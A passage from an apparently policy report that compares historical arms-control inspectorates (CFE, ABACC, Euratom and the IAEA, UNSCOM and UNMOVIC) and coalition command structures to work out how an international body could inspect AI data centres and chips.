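A more serious gap was that the quota depended on what the inspected state declared. Soviet negotiators had spoken of about 1,500 objects of verification, but the data Moscow handed over at the signing listed about 900. Satellites had already shown thousands of pieces of equipment moving east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered, and the Soviet command had reassigned some units to the naval infantry, which it regarded as exempt. Because the first round of inspections was set at 20% of the declared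 objects, the lower figure reduced it from 300 inspections to 180. It also reduced the number of challenge inspections, in which a team could search an area of up to 65 square kilometres that contained no declared site. A state had to accept challenge inspections only up to 15% of its declared-site quota, and each one counted against that quota.

Under an AI agreement that copied this rule, a government would face fewer inspections if it left data centres off its list. Members could avoid this by basing the quota on the number of chips that manufacturers had shipped to the country, which others can count, although this would miss smuggled chips.

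In January 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the committee invited all 14 Eastern states, NATO's former opponents, to send inspectors on NATO inspections, which a NATO country still led. FAS counts 83 such mixed teams by June 1994, and Germany alone offered guest places on more than half of its inspections. General Heinz Loquai, who directed the German verification centre, recalled that the inspected countries at first found it hard to understand why the guests had come. From March 1994 the Eastern agencies could also use NATO's database of force declarations and inspection reports, and 28 of the 30 treaty states took part. By May 1996 the parties had carried out more than 2,500 inspections and disposed of over 58,000 weapons.

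Guests can see the evidence with little effort, but only at sites chosen by the state leading the inspection. NATO's invitation also came after the rivalry had largely ended, so it is weak evidence that an American team would take Chinese guests to a data centre in Japan, or that Japan would let them in. Simonet (2025) calls the treaty defunct but still regards its procedures as a possible model for a ceasefire in Ukraine.

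### Neighbours who inspect each other

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission with two members from each country and a secretariat with six. The two most senior officials, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, swap posts every year. The agency had 100 inspectors in 2024, none of them full-time. They work in their own country's nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions.

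ABACC combines a unified command structure with national inspection teams. A joint secretariat plans the visits and judges the results, but Brazil and Argentina supply the inspectors, and each country's inspectors inspect only the other country.

In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check facility designs, calling up 28 Argentine and 27 Brazilian inspectors. Inspections took 387 inspector-days in Brazil but only 156 in Argentina, so on average an Argentine inspector spent about 14 days at Brazilian plants and a Brazilian about six at Argentine ones. Much of the work in Brazil came from the transfer of spent fuel from the Angra 2 power station to dry storage, which needed inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Seventeen of the inspections were unannounced, 15 of them in Brazil. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections and 98 inspectors.

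The two governments evidently tolerate this difference, although they have equal places on the commission. The members of an AI body would have to do the same. If the number of inspections depended on the number of chips in each country, Chinese teams in America might well have more to do than American teams in China.

Reciprocal inspection puts the most suspicious people on site as inspectors. A speech published by FUNAG, a foundation of the Brazilian foreign ministry, calls this the system's most fundamental advantage, because the states with the greatest interest in the matter get their assurance directly. The drawback is that two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations, and everyone else would have only their word that they were complying.

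Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a second agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The text, which the IAEA publishes, requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements and observations. The IAEA must take account of how effective ABACC's system is, and both agencies must avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo (2025), who has served as ABACC's Secretary, counts more than 3,500 inspections since they began, most of them with the IAEA and over 350 of them unannounced. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits.

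ABACC's secretariat found no evidence in 2024 that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments. One would expect this if both countries are honest, so it gives little idea of how the system would cope with a government that meant to cheat. ABACC's record does show that two states can keep up mutual inspections for more than thirty years.

Using industry staff would be harder to copy. An engineer who knows how a fuel plant works can quickly tell when its accounts look wrong, and an engineer from an AI company would have the same advantage in a data centre. But that engineer would be inspecting a direct competitor, whose code and working methods are highly valuable. Members would probably have to recruit from government laboratories and universities, or limit company engineers to counting chips.

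### One job, one person

Two inspectorates at the same plant can easily duplicate each other's work. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had its own safeguards since 1958, twelve years before the NPT gave the IAEA its present role. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a lawyer at the European Commission, traces the relationship between the two bodies in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, wanted its exports to stay traceable and in civilian use, and European governments also wanted to keep Germany from building a bomb. The European governments transferred their safeguards powers to the Community, which employs its own inspectors. From the IAEA's perspective, this unified European inspectorate is a group of member states checking themselves.

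Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, had fought against that privilege. According to Howlett's *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice* (1990), once governments began to negotiate the NPT, the argument centred on which organisation should have primary responsibility in Western Europe. Under the compromise they reached in the 1970s, the IAEA would make independent measurements, but it would take account of Euratom's work and would observe Euratom's inspectors wherever that was enough to achieve its aims.

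In practice the IAEA sent as many inspectors to observe Euratom's inspections as Euratom sent to carry them out. At plants that handled plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams instead. In *Safeguards in the European Union*, two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describe the resulting waste. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990, and they assume that Euratom took at least as many for its own laboratory, when about half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems. Euratom agreed with this assessment. According to *How EURATOM evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997), a joint review in 1991 concluded that the IAEA was putting vastly more effort into these countries than into others.

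In April 1992 the two organisations signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one job, one person", meaning that a single inspector from either side would do each task. Quality checks would allow both organisations to still reach their own conclusions. At ordinary power reactors, for example, one inspector could carry out each quarterly visit, with the two organisations taking turns. They would also share laboratories, training and research.

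| IAEA inspection effort, in person-days a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First plant for mixed uranium-plutonium fuel | 650 | 330 |
| Second plant for mixed uranium-plutonium fuel | 410 | 290 |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All facilities in the states concerned | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The new rule accounts for only part of the reduction. Two large facilities had closed in the meantime, and the first plant in the table was not fully operating. The German plant is better evidence, because the savings there came mainly from limiting visits to those the IAEA's own criteria required and from sending one inspector to most of them.

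The IAEA's reliance on such shared work remained a sensitive matter. Hans Blix, its Director General, told his board in June 1992 that members would accept a genuine partnership but not the delegation of the IAEA's tasks. The IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions. Equipment made part of this possible. A Euratom inspector could install a surveillance camera for both organisations. The camera was sealed and a device recorded where it had been, so the IAEA could rely on the seal instead of having to trust the inspector. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

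Mildenstein raises the opposite concern in her NEA article, advising caution about efforts to apply the one-person rule without Euratom because the legal basis for doing so is doubtful. Shared inspection also makes surprise visits harder to arrange. Euratom has to take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections, which are announced only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so it keeps inspectors on stand-by. A data centre operator can change what its chips are doing in minutes, and requiring several national teams to assemble first would give the operator time to prepare.

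The early arrangements covered only material that operators had declared. An additional protocol, in force from 2004, gave the IAEA wider access so that it could look for undeclared material, and Euratom plays a smaller part in that search. In one member state, IAEA inspectors used this access and found nuclear material that was not in the accounts because the operator had reported it as used up, discarded or sent to waste. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the Commission issued a formal warning in June 2021. Few details are public, and Mildenstein does not regard the case as a diversion to weapons. The case still shows a second inspectorate finding material that was missing from the first one's records.

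### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Governments have also divided up technical work on AI, but only to test models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

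The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise for the first meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, on academic knowledge, on its use of several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. Small differences in method affected the scores. In a second exercise, the members divided the work by language and compared an automated judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those for cyberattacks. The participants were mainly studying how to run such tests, so the exercises provide little evidence of how far competent teams would disagree over a model's dangers.

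This is roughly the second phase of Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency. His later phases would need a different kind of access. Every institute can test an identical copy of a downloadable model, and if two institutes get different scores, they can compare settings and rerun the test. An inspector depends on a rival for access to its data centre, and may find that the evidence has gone by the second visit. A test measures what a finished model can do, while an inspector has to establish whether a forbidden training run took place. The host may have good reason to conceal such a run, whereas a developer that voluntarily hands over its model usually gains from a credible result.

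Joint tests can still help teams prepare for inspections, as NATO's courses for inspectors did. If small differences in method lead friendly institutes to different scores, they could also lead rival inspectors to different power readings or chip counts, and one side might mistake the difference for cheating. Even close allies interpret rules differently. Canada's first CFE inspectors arrived in Russia on the day the treaty took effect, while the Americans announced their inspection that day and arrived the next, because the two governments disagreed about which step came first. An AI body would need written procedures, and its teams would need to practise them at friendly sites before inspecting anyone who might object.

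### When a second team is worth sending

Suppose, for illustration, that a team visiting a data centre has a 60% chance of noticing a violation. If a second team takes its own measurements and its errors are independent of the first team's, the chance that both miss the violation is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second team relies on the first team's readings, the chance stays at 40%. The real figure lies somewhere between the two, because teams that use the same type of meter or the same chip registry can make the same mistake.

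Repeat visits also use up inspectors. With two teams and two sites, sending one team to each site might give a 60% chance of detection at both, while sending both teams to one site would give 84% there and no chance at the other. A government that wants to cheat and knows the plan will do so at the unvisited site. It therefore makes sense to cover every site first, then randomly choose some for a second visit by a team from a country with different interests. An American inspection followed by a British one gives China little reassurance about a data centre in Texas. A second inspection by a Chinese team, or by one from a country that both China and the United States trust, would give much more.

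The one-person rule suits tasks that leave a record others can check, such as reading a sealed meter or photographing the identifiers on chips. It suits interviews and searches much less, because their results depend heavily on what the inspector thinks to ask or where they choose to look.

Undeclared sites are the hardest to divide among teams because they appear on no timetable. Each member can hope that another will search for them, and a satellite or an informant may give one member a lead that it prefers not to share. NATO's grid ensured that someone visited the less popular countries. An AI body could likewise make a named team responsible for finding each country's missing chips, starting with the difference between how many chips manufacturers shipped there and how many inspectors have counted.

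## One inspectorate under one head: staff, loyalty and intelligence

When a single head runs the inspectorate, members send no teams of their own and rely on what the head's inspectors report. But most people with the expertise to inspect come from the governments and companies being inspected, and most leads about hidden sites come from national intelligence services. The United Nations dealt with both problems in Iraq, first with staff borrowed from governments and later with staff it hired itself.

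### Borrowed inspectors

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM relied on inspectors whom member states lent and kept paying, according to the Arms Control Association. Even its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, as he recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

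A new body could start quickly this way, because governments already employed people who understood such weapons. UNSCOM also exposed much that Iraq had hidden. *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, reports that in 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, Iraq also denied having a biological weapons programme until July 1995, after inspectors had repeatedly confronted it with evidence. The Acronym Institute judges that UNSCOM and the IAEA uncovered programmes well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected.

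Luck also helped expose Iraq's weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that most of the biological programme and parts of the nuclear one were discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute.

To get past Iraqi concealment, UNSCOM began listening to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial receivers and took the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. In 1998 an American device replaced the receivers. It reportedly sent the intercepts by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back (*UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, The Irish Times). UNSCOM therefore no longer controlled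 what its own operation collected.

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' mission. Even if that was true, it would not have reassured Saddam, because the units that hid his weapons also protected him. An intercept that helped an inspector find documents could also help somebody plan a coup.

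A separate operation did more damage. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 2 March that US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without its knowledge. Lippman and Goshko had reported that officials denied any joint plot, but UNSCOM apparently had no part in this operation. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* by Springer explains that American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They allegedly hid antennas in it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

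The Post relied on documents and unnamed officials. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and both of UNSCOM's heads denied knowing about it. Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999) quotes the Post's report that American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and thought it worth taking.

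The inspectors had already left Iraq in 1998 and Iraq was refusing to let them back, so these reports did not end the inspections, but they did make it much harder for UNSCOM ever to return. Russia wanted to abolish it, and the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, says the decision to replace it reflected allegations of bias and spying. The Iraq Inquiry also quotes Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, as calling political problems in the Security Council the "only reason" for UNSCOM's failure. One would expect him to defend his own organisation, but he had a point, since better employment contracts would not have made Russia and the United States agree about Iraq.

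### Employees of the United Nations

A UN panel reviewed the inspections early in 1999. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, yet Springer reports that the panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), by 11 votes to none with four abstentions. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's head.

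UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) made most inspectors UN employees under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNSCOM staff on government contracts could apply, but they had to compete with everyone else. A government could still lend an expert free of charge in special circumstances, if Blix expressly approved. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), the commission was funded by a small share of Iraq's oil export revenue, so no member could put pressure on Blix by threatening to withhold its contribution. An AI body would have no comparable source of money.

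UNMOVIC kept its permanent staff small. It trained outside specialists, put them on a roster and hired them on UN contracts when it needed them. The courses covered weapons, civilian industry, monitoring techniques, Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle a confrontation. Blix lectured at the second course in Paris in November 2000, two years before any of his inspectors entered Iraq.

One division proposed the sites and dates, chose the members of each team and suggested a chief inspector for Blix to appoint. A separate division assessed what the teams brought back. Staff learned about planned visits only if they needed to know, which is an advantage of having one head. Under NATO's system, by contrast, every ally could see which country each team would visit and when.

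Blix let UNMOVIC receive intelligence from governments but not give any in return. Only he and one office could receive it, and the official in charge of that office assessed each item before sharing it with the few staff who could use it. According to the Washington Institute, only Blix and a general from New Zealand saw such material first. They could compare it with other sources before passing it to the inspectors. UNMOVIC staff could ask a supplier to clarify a point or tell it what would interest them, though even this revealed a little about where the inspectors were looking.

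The rule gave governments less reason to share intelligence, since they got nothing in return. Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on intelligence and recruitment might hinder the work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* later reported allegations that inspectors had not received all the intelligence they could have used. The rule also cannot stop a supplier from steering the inspectors. If the United States provided nearly all the leads to an AI body, for example, it could keep the inspectors busy in China by withholding leads on sites elsewhere. The head could limit this by asking several governments for leads and choosing a fixed share of sites at random.

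### Who may refuse an inspector

The IAEA also employs its own inspectors, and its statute forbids them to take instructions from outside the agency. But under its model safeguards agreement, the Director General must propose named inspectors to a state, which has 30 days to accept or reject each one and can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's board. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there.

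Iraq had no such right, at least on paper. A Security Council resolution of November 2002 let UNMOVIC and the IAEA choose their own inspection teams. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) calls the Iraq experience unique and traces it to resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose binding measures. These terms were imposed on a country that had lost a war. Neither the United States nor China would accept an AI inspectorate on those terms, and either could veto a resolution imposing one.

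Inspected states would want some right to refuse inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement grants a broad one, requiring both the host and the accuser to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. Because few people are qualified, a host could block an inspection by rejecting them one at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A state can strike inspectors off the list in advance, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. An AI body could copy this rule and also limit the number of refusals each year.

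Inspectors need protection too. UNMOVIC's inspectors had UN privileges and immunities, and the Secretary-General withdrew the inspectors from Iraq on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. A government could easily accuse inspectors of espionage just after they had read a laboratory's training code, and few experts would take the job without immunity from arrest.

### Right, but unable to prove it

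UNMOVIC inspected sites in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, while the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. (The Congressional Research Service counts fewer inspections, a little over 750 for the two together.) UNMOVIC (2003) reported in February that it had given no notice of any visit, that Iraq had nearly always let the inspectors in promptly, and that they had seen no convincing sign that Iraq knew they were coming. The inspectors had less success with interviews, asking to speak privately with 54 Iraqi scientists but interviewing only 14.

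They found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports Blix's view that banned items might still exist, since a long list remained unaccounted for, but that nobody should conclude that an item existed just because it was unaccounted for.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the group when it published its main report in 2004. The group concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended. UNMOVIC had therefore been right to report that it had found nothing.

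This is encouraging evidence for having a body employ its own staff, but it is limited. Iraq was cooperating under the threat of invasion, and UNMOVIC never had to find a programme that really existed, as UNSCOM had done. UNMOVIC's independence also failed to settle the dispute. The open questions were mostly about material that Iraq claimed to have destroyed in 1991 without inspectors present, and no team could verify that by visiting more buildings.

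The operator of a data centre could end up in the same position if it could not account for a tenth of its chip-hours because somebody had deleted the logs. By Blix's reasoning, inspectors could neither conclude that a forbidden training run had taken place nor rule one out. An AI body would need to start collecting records before any dispute arose, and to treat destroying them as a violation in itself.

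### When access reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspections reveal more than cheating. In their model, one state (the host) might arm in secret and another (the monitor) wants to find out. The host keeps its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt to arm during a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. G is what the host would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the largest reward the host could lose, multiplied by the chance that the monitor finds out, either by detecting the attempt or because the weapons appear.

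Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitor must detect at least 39% of attempts. If that chance doubles to 20%, the monitor must detect at least 93%. Better training algorithms would likewise raise the detection rate an AI agreement needs, because a forbidden run would take less time and give inspectors fewer chances to notice it.

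The second condition limits how much access inspectors can have. Inspectors who see more may also learn how to attack or outdo the host, and at some point the monitor would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if inspectors can catch cheating with less access than the most the host can safely grant. If inspections revealed only cheating, some level of access would always be enough, however strong the temptation to cheat.

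Inspectors in Iraq needed more access than Saddam could allow without risking his own safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people planning a coup. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

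Coe and Vaynman argue, against other scholars, that inspections could have proved that Iraq was not pursuing weapons, because the Iraq Survey Group did prove it at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so its work is weak evidence of what a sovereign state would allow. UNMOVIC's experience also fits their account only partly, since Iraq eventually opened its sites and the United States still invaded.

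Their best example of a solution is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors continuous access to far fewer places. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that distinguished two outwardly identical missiles by their neutron emissions. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the remaining risk acceptable.

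### What an inspector could take from a data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites, which usually hold few military secrets. AI is an exception because the leading data centres, though mostly owned by private companies, hold the weights and code that rivals want.

An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas a missile inspector doesn't gain a missile by seeing one. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending the same file over a connection of one megabit per second would take about 185 days. Searching inspectors on their way out and restricting their instruments to a slow connection would therefore protect the weights fairly well.

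Algorithms are much harder to protect. An experienced engineer could read the training code, remember one new method and explain it to colleagues at home in a few minutes. Searching the engineer would not reveal it. The leak would help the weaker side most, so the leading developer has the strongest reason to keep inspectors away from its code.

Inspectors would also learn how the site is protected and where its guards, network connections, power lines and cooling plant are. The host's rivals could use this information to steal the weights later or to sabotage the building. The draft agreement permits sabotage and military strikes against violators, so a host would have good reason to worry.

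The usual reply is that machines could do the checking and report less than a person would. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. Another technique, confidential computing, runs only code that both sides have approved and shows the data to neither. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. Nobody would need to enter the building, but a host that extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

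These methods could widen the range of acceptable deals, as the missile sensor did. But in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, Fujimoto and Benz say that inspectors have no equivalent physical measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system in advance. That is a serious objection to an agreement about what models can do. It matters less for a FLOP threshold, because chips, power and time are all physical quantities. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* identifies a more basic difficulty in that safer ways of sharing proof are of little use until both sides are willing to make a deal.

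### Equipment that both rivals must trust

UNSCOM's experience with cameras suggests that equipment will not solve the problem of loyalty. The cameras had a legitimate purpose, but the hidden antennas were in the system that transmitted their pictures. A monitoring device in a data centre would be much closer to the secrets. China would suspect a US-built device of copying weights, and the United States would suspect a Chinese-built one of ignoring forbidden training runs in China.

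Both sides could start by publishing the design and having their own engineers examine it, but that would not prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design. They also want new open designs for the chip's security features, which manufacturers would then have to adopt.

Random sampling can help detect tampering during manufacturing. Each side would pick some devices at random from a common batch and take them apart, and the body would install the rest. If a supplier had tampered with 5% of the batch, a sample of 60 would contain at least one bad device about 95% of the time. If it had tampered with only one in a thousand, the same sample would miss every bad device 94% of the time. Sampling therefore works against a supplier that needs to corrupt many devices, as it would to hide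 a training run over thousands of chips, but works badly against one that needs to corrupt only a few to steal a single set of weights. It also depends on each side's engineers being able to recognise a back door.

The remaining risk of theft is easier to control by checking what leaves the device. The host could route everything the device sends through its own equipment, read it, and hold back any message that contains more than the agreed result. For this to work, the device must send its report in a form that the host can read but cannot forge, such as an unencrypted message with a digital signature.

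Somebody then has to guard the devices for years in a building the host controls. Seals and cameras help, as they do for the IAEA and Euratom, and each side could add its own. The few data centres that re-run samples of declared work need stronger protection, because they would hold secrets from both rivals. They could be in a third country, with guards from both sides and a rule that nobody enters alone. Baker and colleagues also advise caution about devices that can enforce the rules as well as check them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise a government that gained control of the equipment could shut down its rival's data centres.

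### Are there enough experts?

UNSCOM could borrow experts from governments because governments had built the kinds of weapons it inspected. Private companies lead the development of AI, as Fujimoto and Benz note, so an international body would have to compete with them for staff. Fewer people in universities and national AI institutes than in these companies have run a training job on tens of thousands of chips.

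Most of the work does not require that experience. A data-centre technician from any country could learn to count chips, match serial numbers, check seals and read power meters. The body would need only a few specialists to decide whether training code matched its declaration or whether an operator had disguised one workload as another. UNMOVIC had just over 100 inspectors in Iraq in early 2003. An AI body might need more, because some proposals call for inspectors to be on site continuously. Four inspectors at each of 100 sites would mean 400 on duty at any time, and perhaps three times as many on the payroll to cover shifts, leave and training.

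A roster like UNMOVIC's would suit the specialists, who could keep their university posts and join missions when called. Company engineers are more of a problem because they may still feel loyal to a former employer or hope for a job with another, even if their contracts forbid them to take outside instructions. The body could require them to sell their shares, keep them from inspecting their former employer's direct competitors, and bar them from working for any inspected laboratory for a year or two after they leave. Each condition would also deter some of the few people who qualify.

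Recruiting more widely would take time. Brazil, India or Kenya could supply many capable engineers, but most of them have never worked on a frontier training run, and the companies that could teach them have little reason to reveal their methods. The body could instead rent a computing cluster where recruits would train models and practise identifying runs that their colleagues had tried to disguise. UNMOVIC had two years to prepare because Iraq was keeping it out. An AI body would have to start training inspectors before its members signed the agreement if they were to be ready when the rules took effect.

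## What coalition operations show about command

Governments have lent soldiers to foreign commanders far more often than they have lent inspectors to a joint body, and armies have written down the usual terms. *Multinational Operations* (2019), a doctrine publication of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguishes three forms of command. In a parallel command, each country's troops take orders from their own headquarters and a coordination centre passes information between them, but nobody commands the whole force. In a lead-nation command, members place their forces under one country but keep each contingent together as a national unit. The lead country supplies the commander and most of the headquarters staff, and probably chooses the working language and procedures. In an integrated command, such as NATO's, one commander works through a staff from all the member countries, and the lower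 headquarters have multinational staffs too.

| Form | Who commands | Military example | Equivalent in an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each government commands its own forces | US-led and Saudi-led forces in the 1991 war against Iraq | Burden-sharing, with national teams and a common timetable |
| Lead nation | An officer of one country, with mostly that country's staff | The US-led force in Iraq after 2003 | Unified command, run by the lead state's officials |
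| Integrated | One commander with a multinational staff | NATO | Unified command, with several nationalities in each team |

The last column is an inference, since the doctrine concerns only military forces.

The Joint Chiefs advise against the parallel form wherever possible because it gives the least control, but coalitions still use it, sometimes combined with another form. In 1991 the United States led the non-Arab forces and Saudi Arabia led the Arab ones, while a council coordinated the two. Countries can also take turns as lead nation, as they did in Afghanistan from 2002 until February 2007, when the United States took over permanently. An AI body could rotate its head too, much as ABACC's two senior officials swap posts every year. But a government planning a forbidden training run could wait until its own official was in charge, so the other side would need a deputy with full access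 to the records.

Under all three forms, governments keep the final say over their own troops. A US president cannot give up national command of American forces and can end their participation at any time. A soldier in a coalition therefore has two chains of command, one to the coalition's commander and one to the soldier's own government. Governments lend the commander limited authority, often for a particular task. In January 1991, for example, France put its Daguet Division under an American general, Gary Luck. He put American paratroopers, artillery and engineers under the division's French commander, Bernard Janvier, who later wrote that 4,200 Americans had served under his orders. The division crossed into Iraq on 24 February and captured the town of As Salman, its objective, two days later. Soon afterwards, nearly all the American units went back to American commanders. A government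 that would never transfer its inspectors permanently might lend them on similar terms for one named inspection.

The U.S. Army's field manual *FM 3-16* (2024) distinguishes unity of command, in which one person can give orders to everybody, from unity of effort, which requires only that people coordinate and cooperate toward common objectives, even if they belong to different organisations. The Army considers unity of effort essential and unity of command harder to attain, since many governments are reluctant to let foreigners command their forces. It also expects some contingents to be in direct contact with their political leaders at home, which can make coordination easier but causes friction if those leaders give orders. A seconded inspector would be in much the same position, because their employer would still be a government.

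### Which coalitions win

In *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) examined 492 major battles in 62 wars between 1900 and 2003. They counted 228 battlefield coalitions, meaning forces from at least two political communities that fought together in the same battle. The coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while armies fighting alone won 45%. Part of the difference may arise because states have good reason to join a side that already looks likely to win.

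Experience of fighting together made a larger difference. Coalitions won nearly 60% of their battles if at least two members had recently fought a major battle together, but only 40% if none had. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer found this advantage both among coalitions that outnumbered their enemy and among those that were outnumbered. Among coalitions whose members had already promised in writing to defend each other, the experienced ones still won 60% more battles than the inexperienced. The exceptions were coalitions that included American forces and those made up entirely of democracies, which won more often than they lost whether or not they had experience. Some of the effect could again be selection, because partners who lose their first battle badly may never fight a second one together.

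There is less evidence on command itself. *Organizing for performance* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2020) found that 178 of 480 major land battles involved at least one coalition, and used organisation theory to explain why some coalitions fought better than others. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer argue that a coalition's command structure has to suit the resources each partner brings, which implies that no single structure is best for every coalition. In *Successful Military Coalitions*, Morey (2018) also objects to treating all coalitions alike, and argues that a coalition's chances of victory depend partly on whether it leaves control mainly with its members or takes it away from them.

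The British and French armies tried several command arrangements in the first months of the First World War. Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, told Sir John French, his commander in France, that French would never serve under an allied general. Britain had a small army and few reserves, and it needed troops for its empire. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he had authority over all the allied troops in the theatre. In September 1914 the allies argued about where the British would stand in the counter-offensive on the river Marne, and the delay gave the Germans more time to prepare their defences. Sir John French then accepted Joffre's direction for the battle and took back his independence afterwards.

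In October they settled on a split command. Sir John French commanded all the British troops, while General Ferdinand Foch commanded the French troops in the area and worked alongside him. By the First Battle of Ypres, the two armies were so intermingled that each had to approve the other's orders, yet they held off the German attack. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer conclude that American planners may have to give up their preference for unity of command, because imposing it on reluctant partners could do more harm than good.

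Members of an AI verification body would start with no experience of working together. Military exercises help, but Cappella Zielinski and Grauer warn that they cannot replace combat experience. Rehearsals may help inspectors more than soldiers, because counting chips at a friendly data centre is quite similar to counting them at a hostile one.

### What the commander in Afghanistan could not order

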